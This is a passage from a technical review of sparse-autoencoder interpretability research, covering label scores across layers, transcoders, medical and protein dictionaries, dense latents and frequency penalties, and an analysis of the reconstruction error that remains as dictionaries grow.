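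This doesn't explain why the early layers of Gemma did badly. Paulo and colleagues give one latent in layer 0 a label that begins "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", which scored 0.70 on one test and 0.57 on the other. A label for feminine pronouns in layer 5 scored 0.95 and 0.88. The first label reads like an explainer's attempt to cover a list of unrelated words. If many early latents in the residual stream fire on such lists, they would be hard to label even though each word is simple. But the two studies also differ in model, site and test, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

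Late latents may do badly because they have more to do with the model's next word than with the text so far. Intervention scores, which test how well a label describes what a latent makes the model write, rose with depth in Gemma 2 9B. At layer 32 of 42, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A study that labels latents only by the input that activates them would therefore undercount what people can describe in late layers. In GPT-2 Small, however, the raters made sense of only 63 percent of the latents in the last layer, even though they could see which tokens each latent promoted.

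The labelled share can also stay flat across layers while the labels themselves change, because a simple label such as "the word *stop*" counts the same as a complex one such as "a promise that the speaker later breaks". Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, write labels in a structured language instead of free prose, which lets them measure how complex the latents are at each layer. Their labels are as accurate as free-prose ones, but shorter and more consistent.

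*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a suite of 256 open dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, could in principle show how the labelled share varies with depth. It covers all 32 layers, with dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 latents and an L0 of about 50. However, the researchers tested labels only in the residual stream of layers 7, 15 and 23, using the smaller width. GPT-4o read the 20 passages that activated each latent most strongly, described the pattern and graded it from 1 to 5. The researchers also checked some of the latents by hand and found no discernible pattern in about 10 percent of them.

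The other 90 percent is a generous figure because it includes latents graded 2, which the rubric defines as a broad theme that lacks structure, and because GPT-4o never had to apply its description to new passages. The test also covered baseline SAEs with an L0 of around 150, three times that of the TopK dictionaries. On these strongly activating passages, He and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

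### Residual stream, MLP output and transcoders

In *Llama Scope*, the residual-stream dictionaries generally reconstruct activations better than those for attention and MLP outputs. *Llama Scope* suggests that several layers may build up one feature together, so each layer's output contains only a small piece of it.

Their formula for explained variance may favour sites whose average activation is further from zero, because it divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation vector rather than by its squared distance from the average. For the token "stop" in the worked example, this would put the unexplained share at 8 percent instead of 17.

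Labels for features in the residual stream score only slightly higher than labels for features in MLP outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, Paulo and colleagues report median scores of 0.81 for fuzzing and 0.83 for detection in the residual stream, compared with 0.79 for both at the MLP output. Their paper gives the width of these dictionaries as 262,000 latents in one place and 65,000 in another. If the dictionaries at the two sites had different widths, that alone could produce a gap of this size.

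Transcoders have a larger advantage, and it was measured in a better-controlled comparison. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained transcoders and SAEs of the same width for the same MLP outputs, with 32 active latents in every row of the table. Their transcoders include the skip connection described earlier, a matrix that passes the input directly to the output. They scored 500 latents from each dictionary, testing each latent on 50 passages where it was active, drawn evenly from weak to strong activations, and 50 where it was inactive.

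| Model | Latents | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: transcoder | Detection: SAE | Detection: transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 74.6% | 86.4% | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 78.4% | 89.5% | 72.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 77.2% | 85.7% | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 80.5% | 84.6% | 75.8% | 79.6% |

The labels for transcoder latents also worked better on weak activations and produced fewer false alarms. Width and L0 match, so neither can explain the gap. The gap shrinks to about 4 points on Gemma 2 2B, the largest model in the table, so the full gap may not appear in much larger models.

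Part of the advantage may come from the dictionaries' different inputs. A transcoder's encoder takes the residual stream entering the MLP, while the SAE's encoder takes the MLP's output, where labels also scored slightly lower in Llama 3.1 8B. The study doesn't include an SAE on the residual stream, and when Paulo and Belrose replaced latents with their labels in Pythia 160M, a transcoder and a residual-stream SAE gave similar results. The recommendation to switch to transcoders is therefore best supported for people who would otherwise train SAEs on MLP outputs.

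Better labels also don't guarantee that a dictionary covers more of the computation. On Pythia 160M, a transcoder without the skip connection scored 85 percent on fuzzing, far above the SAE, but putting it in the model raised the prediction loss by 1.23 percent, compared with 1.10 percent for the SAE. With the skip connection, which has no latents to label, the loss rose by 0.73 percent.

### Medical text

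Most latents in general-purpose dictionaries represent patterns that are common in general text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs only on medical questions and answers, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The dictionaries had between 16,000 and a million latents, with a target L0 that rose from 20 to about 650 as they got wider. Across the range of L0, they explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than Gemma Scope, an open suite of general dictionaries for the same models.

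O'Neill and colleagues also report higher label scores, but the test favoured their dictionaries. GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels, and the passages came from the medical collection, which is not the kind of text Gemma Scope's dictionaries were trained on. The collection has about 50 million tokens, and they used 49 million for training and 49 million for the label tests, so the two sets must overlap almost entirely. The score comparison also involves dictionaries of 32,000 and 65,000 latents, and if the medical one was the wider, its width would have helped its score as well.

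The difference is clearer in the printed examples than in the scores. Labels from the medical dictionary include "Infectious Mononucleosis", with an F1 of 1.00, and "Taste Sensations", with 0.94. Gemma Scope's labels on the same text include one for the word "often", with 0.98, and one for forms of "get", with 0.99. Both sets would pass almost any threshold and so count equally towards a labelled share, although only the first would help someone who wants to know how the model handles a diagnosis. Medicine also has an unusually rich vocabulary, with a textbook term for almost any clinical concept a latent might represent.

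### A protein-structure model

Boltz-1 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins from their amino acid sequences. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a dictionary of 2,048 latents, 256 of them active at a time, at layer 20 of the model's 48-layer trunk. They used the odd-one-out test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Instead of text, the judge saw stretches of protein with some amino acids highlighted.

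Of the 141 latents in the sample, 61 scored better than guessing at the 5 percent significance level, and about 7 would do so by chance alone. Only 17, or 12 percent, reached the 50 percent accuracy that Jedryszek and Crook set as their pass mark. Neither figure is the labelled share for the whole dictionary, because the sample came only from latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency. They chose that range after an earlier attempt with frequently active latents, almost none of which were clearly interpretable.

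Biology may not be the only reason for the low share, because the dictionary is also very dense. On each amino acid, 256 of the 2,048 latents are active, so the average latent is active on one in eight amino acids. The average latent in the smaller *Llama Scope* dictionaries is active on about one token in 650. A language-model dictionary as dense as this one might also have a low labelled share.

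The judge also did poorly on proteins in an early version of the test, which limited its answers to 16 tokens. It scored 17 percent on 20 control latents that each plainly track one amino acid. With 512 tokens it scored 97 percent. Without those controls, the researchers could have concluded that the dictionary was uninterpretable when the problem was the test setup.

Even with the longer answers, the judge relied mostly on which amino acids were highlighted. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right 36 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the judge, and it passed 16 of the same 17 latents. In the 150 trials where the odd one out had the same most common amino acid as the others, the judge was right 15 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Latents for single amino acids are weak evidence of what a network has learned, since SAEs find hundreds of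 them even in a protein model with shuffled weights.

Some of the latents nevertheless track more than the identity of a single amino acid. In a separate step, Claude wrote a description of each latent. Jedryszek and Crook used a curated protein database and predicted structures to check the descriptions of the 17 latents that passed the odd-one-out test. All 17 descriptions named the right amino acid. The context they gave, such as "binds zinc", was confirmed in 11 of the 16 cases where it could be tested. One latent fires on a particular histidine in a sequence typical of kinases, a family of enzymes. That histidine is 114 times as common among the histidines the latent fires on as among histidines in general. Another latent, for amino acids that bind zinc, failed the odd-one-out test with a score of 42 percent, although its description was correct.

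These specific latents were also less stable across seeds. The kinase latent and all four zinc latents fell below the researchers' stability threshold, which is based on how closely a latent's direction matches its best counterpart in two retrained dictionaries. Latents that respond to nearly every occurrence of an amino acid were much more stable. Discarding latents below the threshold would have removed some of the most informative labels in the sample.

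The odd-one-out test doesn't require a description, so in principle it could pass a latent whose pattern biologists have never named. But a judge that relies on amino-acid identity will mostly pass latents for something that already has a name. Checking the descriptions can likewise only confirm what someone has already annotated. The annotations used don't mark where a protein crosses a cell membrane, so the researchers couldn't score descriptions that mentioned this, even though biologists have a word for it.

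Where humans have few names for the structures a model may detect, a low labelled share may reflect the limits of the judge and the catalogue as much as those of the dictionary. The 124 latents that failed could respond to unnamed structures, to named ones that the judge missed, or to nothing consistent. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing an odd one out with the same amino acids as the other four, so that a judge could succeed only by recognising the context.

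## Latents that are active on a large share of tokens

Jedryszek and Crook left the most frequently active protein latents out of their sample because almost none of the ones they had tried made sense. Dictionaries for language models have latents like these too. Researchers call a latent dense if it fires on a large share of tokens, usually more than 10 percent. A dictionary has few dense latents, but they make up a sizeable share of the latents active on any given token.

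In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents mainly in open dictionaries of 16,384 latents, one for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. In the last layer's dictionary, they found 21 dense latents of one kind, which they reported as 20 percent of all its dense latents. That implies a total of about 105, or 0.6 percent of the dictionary. Each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, so together they account for at least 10 of the latents active on an average token. If they fired on 20 percent of tokens on average, they would account for 21. If the dictionary also had an L0 of 80, someone who labelled every latent except the dense ones could report that 99.4 percent of latents had labels, although only 74 percent of the latents active on an average token would have them.

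In a set of research notes from March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind take this to an extreme. They imagine a dictionary for a site with $N$ dimensions, in which $N$ latents rebuild the whole activation vector and each of the others fires on one particular pair of words. With 131,072 latents and 2,304 dimensions, more than 98 percent of the latents would have excellent labels and would explain almost nothing. They recommend also reporting an average label score that, like the share of active latents labelled, weights each latent by how often it fires:

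$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, and $s_i$ is its label score. In the imagined dictionary, about 2,300 meaningless latents and about one latent for a pair of words would be active on a typical token, so the weighted score would be close to the meaningless latents' score.

### Why the passages seldom suggest a label

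The standard tests hardly work on dense latents. Detection needs passages on which the latent never fires. If a latent fired on a random 10 percent of tokens, 97 percent of 32-token passages would contain at least one firing. Real dense latents often fire in long runs, which leaves more passages without any firing, but researchers may still exclude these latents, as Shen did with those that fired on more than a quarter of the passages.

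An explainer also looks for something the highlighted words have in common, but the words that activate a dense latent may be unrelated in meaning. If a latent fires on the first ten tokens of every sentence, for example, the highlighted words share only their position. The words may also be unrelated when a latent is best described by what it makes the model write, like the reputation latent that Paulo and colleagues found.

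Dense latents may also have no interpretable meaning. For years researchers tended to assume that they were noise or a side effect of training. The next experiment tests whether they are a side effect of training.

### Deleting the dense directions and training again

Sun and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary on the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They then removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from every activation vector and trained a new dictionary on what remained. The new dictionary had almost no dense latents, though it should have had about as many as the first if the training procedure produced them regardless of the data. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equally large set of non-dense latents, and a dictionary trained on the result had far more dense latents. The findings were the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

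Longer training didn't help to remove dense latents either. Their number settled within about 100,000 training steps and then stayed level.

So dense latents depend on something in the activations. This doesn't show that the network uses the dense directions as variables, because a dictionary would need frequently active latents for any direction that carries a lot of activity on most tokens. The control also isn't perfectly matched to the main experiment. It deleted the same number of latents but probably less of the activity, because sparse latents probably account for much less of the variance.

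### Pairs that point in opposite directions

Many dense latents come in pairs whose directions are almost exactly opposite. A latent's activation can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is +3, one latent fires at 3, and if it is −2, the other fires at 2. The two never fire together, and if the quantity is seldom near zero, each could fire on around half of all tokens.

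Sun and colleagues measure this with a score for each latent $i$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\left(\text{sim}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\right) \cdot \text{sim}\left(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\right)\right)$$

$W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$ are the latent's encoder and decoder vectors, and sim is the cosine similarity between each vector and the corresponding vector of another latent $j$. The score multiplies the two similarities, so an encoder similarity of −0.97 and a decoder similarity of −0.95 give a score of 0.92. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers found that scores near 1 occur only when both similarities are close to −1. Most latents that fire on more than 30 percent of tokens score above 0.9. The researchers found the same trend in GPT-2, in other layers, and in both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries.

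If most dense latents belong to such pairs, the roughly 105 in the last layer represent far fewer than 105 separate quantities. A labeller who looks at one latent in a pair sees only half of what the pair represents.

The directions of these latents may be partly arbitrary. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, found that dense latents in dictionaries trained from different seeds spanned the same subspace, although the individual latents differed. Suppose two quantities, $a$ and $b$, are both present on every token. A dictionary can represent them with one latent for $a$ and one for $b$, or with one for $a+b$ and one for $a-b$. Two latents are active either way (if the quantities change sign, there are four latents, of which two are active), so the choices are equally sparse and nothing in the training objective favours the first. Someone labelling the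 latent for $a+b$ might fail even if $a$ and $b$ both had simple names.

### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues sort dense latents into six classes, with an automatic test for each. They chose the cut-offs for illustration and don't expect the tests to be perfect.

| Class | What the test measures | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Above 0.4, positive or negative |
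| Context-binding | Share of changed verdicts that go the right way in a steering test | Above 0.75 |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder vector's length that lies in ten directions the output matrix nearly ignores | Above 0.2 |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens that begin with the same character | At least 90% |
| Meaningful-word | AUROC for predicting when the latent fires from the word's part of speech | Above 0.75 |
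| Principal-component | Cosine similarity with the direction in which activations vary most | Above 0.75 |

To test for position, the researchers ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the model. They measured how far each activation vector extends along the latent's direction, ignoring the firing threshold because they suspected that the direction itself carries the position. A correlation of 0.4 with position leaves most of the variation unexplained, but the classified latents have clearly higher correlations than the rest, and the printed examples support the interpretation. One latent fires at the start of paragraphs and is unaffected by inserting extra line breaks, so it seems to track paragraphs rather than line breaks. It makes sense that position latents are active on many tokens, because every token has a position and that position is always relevant to what comes next.

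**Alphabet** latents have the clearest descriptions. As Zhuo and colleagues did for their labels, the researchers applied the model's output matrix to each latent's direction and listed the 100 tokens whose scores it raises most and the 100 it lowers most. In the last layer, 114 latents have a list in which at least 90 percent of the tokens begin with the same character, but only 21 of these latents are dense. One of the 114 covers words that begin with "br" and fires on only 0.6 percent of tokens. Another fires on 16 percent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens in its list begin with R. "Begins with R" describes this latent's effect on the output but would be a poor label for when it fires, since far fewer than 16 percent of English words begin with R.

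**Meaningful-word** latents fire on nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The researchers tested this on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, in which linguists marked each word's part of speech. For many dense latents in the early layers, the AUROC is about 0.8 when predicting whether the latent fires from whether the token is a meaningful word. Because this predictor is yes-or-no, the AUROC is the average of the share of the latent's active tokens that are meaningful words and the share of its silent tokens that are not. Single parts of speech predicted firing less well, except for nouns and proper nouns combined.

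**Principal-component** latents have a mathematical description but no label. The first principal component is the direction in which the activations vary most, and one pair of dense latents reconstructs most of it. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another workshop paper, had reported that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance. The fuller study confirmed this only for that pair. Other dense latents don't lie mainly within even the top five components, so they can't all be reconstructing the directions with the most variance. Changing the dictionary's size or L0 neither removed the pair nor added many like it.

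#### Latents that act on the model's confidence

**Nullspace** latents make up 40 percent of the dense latents in the last layer's dictionary, more than any other class. Some directions in the residual stream hardly change the score of any token, so a latent that points in one of them has little direct effect on what the model predicts. The researchers ranked all directions by how strongly the output matrix responds to them, and counted a latent as nullspace-aligned if more than 20 percent of its encoder vector's length lies in the bottom ten. Fewer than 0.5 percent of all latents meet this threshold, but 75 percent of those are dense.

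These latents could still affect how confident the model is. Before the model computes its scores, a normalisation step rescales the residual vector to a standard size. Suppose the part of the vector that directly affects the scores has length 3 and the rest has length 4. The whole vector then has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the first part to 0.6. Without the rest, the first part would have length 1. If there are only two likely tokens and the first part gives one of them a lead of 5 points when its length is 1, that token's probability is 95 percent with the rest of the vector present and 99 percent without it. A model can therefore make itself less certain by writing more into directions that don't directly affect the scores.

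Sun and colleagues tested this by removing one latent direction at a time and measuring the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when the model is less certain. Some nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than 50 randomly chosen latents. Removing the most influential pair lowered the entropy, and most of this effect disappeared when the researchers held the rescaling fixed, as expected if the explanation is right. The combined activation of the pair also tracked the entropy closely.

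But some nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and the researchers suspect that these carry other internal signals. The 20 percent cut-off is also loose. A random direction would have about 7 percent of its length in the bottom ten of this model's 2,304 dimensions, and a latent that just meets the cut-off has only 4 percent of its squared length there. The label "nullspace-aligned" therefore describes where part of a latent's encoder points, and it explains only the latents whose effect on entropy the researchers confirmed.

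### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

A single label works only if a latent means the same thing everywhere, which may not be true of context-binding latents. These occur mostly in the middle layers and fire on long stretches of text whose subject differs from one text to the next. One pair at layer 12 separates facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Given five passages from a single text where the first latent of the pair fires, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote labels such as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series". Given passages from different texts, it wrote vague labels such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

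Any latent might get an overly specific label from a single text, so Sun and colleagues tested whether the specific meanings have a causal effect. The procedure for each pair was as follows:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases in it, at least five tokens long, on which each latent fired.
2. They let the model continue the text, and a judge decided whether the continuation was more like the phrases for the first latent, more like those for the second, or unclear.
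3. They removed the pair's direction from the activations, added back one of the two latents at twice the strength it had shown in that text, and let the model continue again. They did this for each latent in turn.
4. They counted the cases where steering changed the judge's verdict, and the share of these in which it changed towards the latent they had added.

If steering had no systematic effect, about half of the changed verdicts would go the right way. For two of the pairs the researchers describe in detail, 76.5 and 81.5 percent did. They plotted only pairs with at least 40 changed verdicts, and with 40 changes, a share of 75 percent or more would occur by chance about once in 900 tries. Testing many pairs makes a lucky result more likely, but several pairs in the middle layers scored this well.

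They then had the judge compare the continuations with phrases from other texts on which the same latents fire. For the 11 pairs listed, 2 to 5 percent of verdicts were "unclear" when the phrases came from the same text, compared with 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. The researchers take this as a sign that the latents may work as a register, a slot that holds whichever concept is currently active.

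The rise in "unclear" verdicts is weaker evidence than the changed verdicts, because a continuation of a text about a casino will usually resemble other phrases from that text and seldom resemble phrases about healthcare, whatever the latent means. A latent with one fixed but abstract meaning, such as "the main subject, as opposed to the background", could also produce both results. It would fire on casino facts in one text and on healthcare in another, and steering towards it would bring back the main subject of whichever text the model was continuing. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a general feature that is hard to interpret. Either way, the latent would fail a detection test that mixes passages from many texts, although it carries information that the model appears to use.

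### How dense latents change with depth

The share of dense latents is nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 23 of Gemma 2 2B and rises in the last two layers. The first five layers have brief spikes of latents, mostly meaningful-word latents, that fire on slightly more than 5 or 10 percent of tokens. The spikes disappear at cut-offs of 20 and 30 percent, and the researchers attribute them to chance differences between training runs.

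The kind of dense latent changes more across layers than the number does. Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are prominent before layer 10, while latents that track position in the whole text occur at every depth. Alphabet latents are dense only in the last layer. Sun and colleagues also measured the angles between the subspaces that dense latents span in different layers. Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers have a third. Random sets of 100 sparse latents showed little overlap, with angles close to 90 degrees for every pair of layers.

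Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents. The proportion looks higher in the last layer, where nullspace latents account for 40 percent and alphabet latents for 20 percent, but some of those nullspace latents have no known function. They suggest that some of the unexplained latents may be noisy mixtures of several sparse features, but they don't yet have a test to distinguish these from truly dense latents. Their classification is also based on only one model and one dictionary size.

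### Dense latents in a very large transcoder

Dense latents can remain even in a very large dictionary, although dictionaries split broad latents into narrower ones as they grow. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Batson examined the ten most frequently active latents in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later ones. Chen and Batson have plausible interpretations for six of the ten. Several concern basic syntax: one fires on content words, one on commas, one on line breaks, and another at places where a sentence could end.

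They were surprised that interpretable dense latents remained at this size, and they suspect that all ten have some interpretable role. The evidence for that is thin, since they have no interpretation for four of the ten and describe the other six interpretations as their best attempts. They also ask readers to treat the results in this update like early work that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

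Chen and Batson found no sign that the dense latents form opposite pairs. The two that look most like opposites in meaning, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, have a cosine similarity of only −0.14. They point out that SAEs and transcoders solve different problems. An SAE needs a pair of latents to reconstruct a quantity that can be positive or negative. A transcoder latent describes something the MLP layers compute, and there is no reason for each computation to have a partner with the reverse effect. The pairs in SAEs may therefore reflect how an SAE has to represent information more than how the network uses it.

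### Penalising latents that fire too often

Smith and colleagues tried to remove the dense latents through training. They note that the usual sparsity penalty does not depend on how firing is distributed across latents. A dictionary of 1,000 latents has an L0 of 20 if each latent fires on 2 percent of tokens. It has about the same L0 if 20 latents fire on half of all tokens and the other 980 fire on about 1 percent. If the dense latents reduce the reconstruction error, the training objective does not discourage them.

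Their alternative adds a term that grows with the square of the firing rate. Up to a constant, the penalty is

$$\sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the rate at which the extra term begins to dominate. With $p_0$ at 10 percent, a latent that fires on 1 percent of tokens costs 0.011, hardly more than the 0.010 it would cost under L0. A latent that fires on half of all tokens costs 3.0 instead of 0.5.

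In dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B's chat version, a new penalty removed most of the dense latents and left the rest of the distribution of firing rates much the same. Reconstruction was slightly worse than for a standard JumpReLU dictionary with the same L0, but still compared well with TopK and Gated dictionaries.

The effect on labels depends on how the latents are weighted. When every latent counted equally, there was no clear pattern, and JumpReLU dictionaries of both kinds did slightly worse than Gated and TopK ones. When latents were weighted by how often they fire, the new penalty tended to beat standard JumpReLU, although Gated dictionaries scored best at low L0. These frequency-weighted scores fell as L0 rose in nearly all the dictionaries. With the new penalty they rose again at high L0, which the researchers have no good explanation for. In the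 two kinds of dictionary that they examined by firing rate, frequently active latents scored lower at every level of sparsity.

A dictionary can get better scores without being closer to the network's own variables, because splitting a dense latent lowers the penalty. Replacing one latent that fires on half of all tokens with ten that each fire on a different 5 percent reduces the penalty from 3.0 to 0.75. A latent for the distance from the last full stop could become ten latents for that distance in legal text, in recipes and so on. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility, and say that the new penalty may merely be "sweeping the problem under the rug". A reader makes a similar objection in a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the notes that describes the penalty. On this view, dense latents might be the axes of a subspace that really is dense,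 and breaking them up would then improve the label scores but take the dictionary further from the model's features. The researchers replied that something of this kind was quite plausible, and that they had published the method as an idea for others to build on.

Sun and colleagues' retraining experiment strengthens the objection because it suggests that the dense subspace is a property of the activations. A penalty changes only the dictionary, not what the network writes into the residual stream, so whatever the dense latents used to reconstruct must either be reconstructed by latents that fire less often or become part of the reconstruction error.

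Standard training may break up some frequent concepts even without such a penalty. According to the notes for *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a release of open dictionaries, latents for general concepts such as parts of speech suffer badly from feature absorption, and Matryoshka SAEs should represent these concepts much better. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, so the first latents have to reconstruct the vector reasonably well without the rest. If the notes are right, the number of dense latents in a standard dictionary underestimates the number of frequently active variables in the network, and a frequency penalty lowers the count further.

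*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses the penalty in its widely available SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models. It combines this penalty on frequent latents with one that steers L0 towards a target. In a test on about 51 million tokens, an aggressive version removed every latent that fires on more than 10 percent of tokens. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the more frequent of the remaining latents still had slightly lower label scores. Dictionaries trained with this penalty will contain no dense latents, so counting them no longer measures how much of the network's activity is dense.

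## The part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct

The reconstruction error can contain dense activity that the dictionary fails to capture, features too rare to have their own latent, and distortions that the dictionary introduces. Researchers have tried to separate these components by checking which part of the error shrinks as dictionaries grow and which part they can predict from the activation vector.

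### A floor under the error

Larger dictionaries reconstruct better, but perhaps only up to a point. When Gao and colleagues fitted a power law to the error of their dictionaries, adding a constant that doesn't depend on dictionary size made the fit substantially better. For GPT-4 dictionaries with $n$ latents, $k$ of them active, their fit is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}$$

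$L$ is the FVU. The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, and the second is a floor that depends only on $k$. Putting numbers into the formula gives these values:

| Active latents | Dictionary size | Part that shrinks | Floor | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,072 | 22% | 20% | 42% |
| 32 | 16.8 million | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 128 | 131,072 | 16% | 18% | 34% |
| 128 | 16.8 million | 5% | 18% | 23% |

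With 32 active latents, each doubling of the dictionary cuts the first term by about 11 percent, so halving that term takes a dictionary about 70 times as large. Expanding the dictionary from 16.8 million latents to 1.2 billion would lower the FVU from 30 to 25 percent.

The floor is an extrapolation, since even the largest dictionary in the study has a reconstruction error well above it. It also can't hold for large $k$, because reconstruction becomes trivial once $k$ approaches the number of dimensions.

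The simplest account of the power law has no floor. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, assume that every feature is either on or off and needs one latent. The best dictionary of $N$ latents then covers the $N$ most common features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the error left over is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, which goes to zero. At 32 active latents, Gao and colleagues' fit has an exponent of 0.16, so in this model the frequencies would fall a little faster than in inverse proportion to rank. A floor therefore suggests that the activations contain something besides on-off features, or that the dictionaries don't learn such features perfectly. (Michaud and colleagues also show that a common curved feature could absorb many latents and leave rarer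 features unlearned.)

Noise is one possible explanation for the error that remains as dictionaries grow. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a random vector among 131,072 random directions captures about 1.0 percent of its squared length. Among 16.8 million directions, 128 times as many, the best match captures about 1.4 percent. The error from noise would therefore look almost constant in a plot of error against dictionary size.

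### Splitting the error with a linear regression

Engels and colleagues looked at the error vector itself. They used open dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activation vectors from 300 texts. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct. Writing $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the error, they looked for the matrix $b^*$ that best predicts it from the activation vector:

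$$b^* = \arg\min_b \sum \|b\,x - e\|^2, \qquad e = b^*x + r$$

The regression also has a constant term, omitted here. They call $b^*x$ the linear error and the remainder $r$ the nonlinear error. They fitted the matrix on 150,000 vectors and tested it on the other 97,000.

The error is a function of $x$, since the SAE computes its reconstruction from $x$, but a *linear* function may not predict it. If the dictionary has no latent for some direction, the error on every token includes the component of $x$ along that direction, which a matrix can extract exactly. But a matrix cannot reproduce error that appears or disappears depending on which latents the SAE keeps. In the earlier example with the token "stop", most of the error came from dropping latent 3, which scored 1.0 while latent 2 scored 1.1. If latent 2 had scored 0.9, the SAE would have kept latent 3 and that part of the error would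 have disappeared.

The share of the error vector's variance that the regression predicts ($R^2$) ranged from 15 to 72 percent. It fell as dictionaries got wider and as L0 rose. To see how much of the activation neither the dictionary nor the regression explains, Engels and colleagues define

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\left(x,\; \hat{x} + b^*x\right)$$

The nonlinear FVU is roughly the ordinary FVU multiplied by the share of the error that the regression can't predict, $1 - R^2$. It would be about 15 percent for a dictionary with an FVU of 30 percent and an $R^2$ of 50 percent, and also for a wider one with an FVU of 22 percent and an $R^2$ of 32 percent.

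### Predicting the size of the error

The size of the error was easier to predict than the error vector. Engels and colleagues fitted a single direction $a^*$ so that the dot product $a^* \cdot x$ would match the squared length of the error, $\|e\|^2$. They report that this explains 70 to 95 percent of the variance, although it explains less in the first few layers and drops steeply in the last few. In one set of Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, the full activation vector predicted the error much better than the token's identity, the number of active latents, the length of the activation vector or the model's loss did, except in the first few layers, where token identity worked better.

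A linear function can predict a vector's squared length if the vector is a sum of features that have perpendicular directions and are each either absent or present at a fixed strength. Suppose one feature has strength 3 along the first axis and another has strength 2 along the second. If at least one is present, the vector is $(3, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ or $(3, 2)$, and its squared length is 9, 4 or 13. The dot product with $a = (3, 2)$ gives the same three numbers.

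The prediction gets only slightly worse when the strengths vary. Engels and colleagues work out a case where each strength follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. They report a correlation of 0.73 between the prediction and the true squared length, but their formula gives 0.90, or an $R^2$ of 0.82.

They then used this test to judge whether a vector looks like a sum of features. Across 329 dictionaries, the squared length of $x$ was almost perfectly predictable from $x$, as expected if activations are sums of many features. The linear error scored notably higher on the test than the nonlinear error, which they take as evidence that the nonlinear error is not a sparse sum of features.

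However, a low score doesn't rule out features. A quantity that takes the values −3, 0 and 3 equally often has squared lengths of 9, 0 and 9, and no linear function of the quantity predicts these squared lengths better than their average does. Many dense latents come in pairs that represent a quantity with both signs, so an error made of such quantities would score low even if the network used all of them.

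### How the two parts change as dictionaries grow

Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers they studied, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stays nearly constant as the dictionary grows, as long as L0 is fixed. Reconstruction improves because the linear part of the error shrinks. The same pattern appears on individual tokens. In other layers, the nonlinear part also seems to shrink somewhat, but only a few combinations of width and L0 were available there.

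If the nonlinear part of the error stays constant at every dictionary size, the total error can't fall below it. At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, the fitted floor for the total error is higher than the nonlinear part. If that extrapolation holds, even a very large dictionary would leave some linear error.

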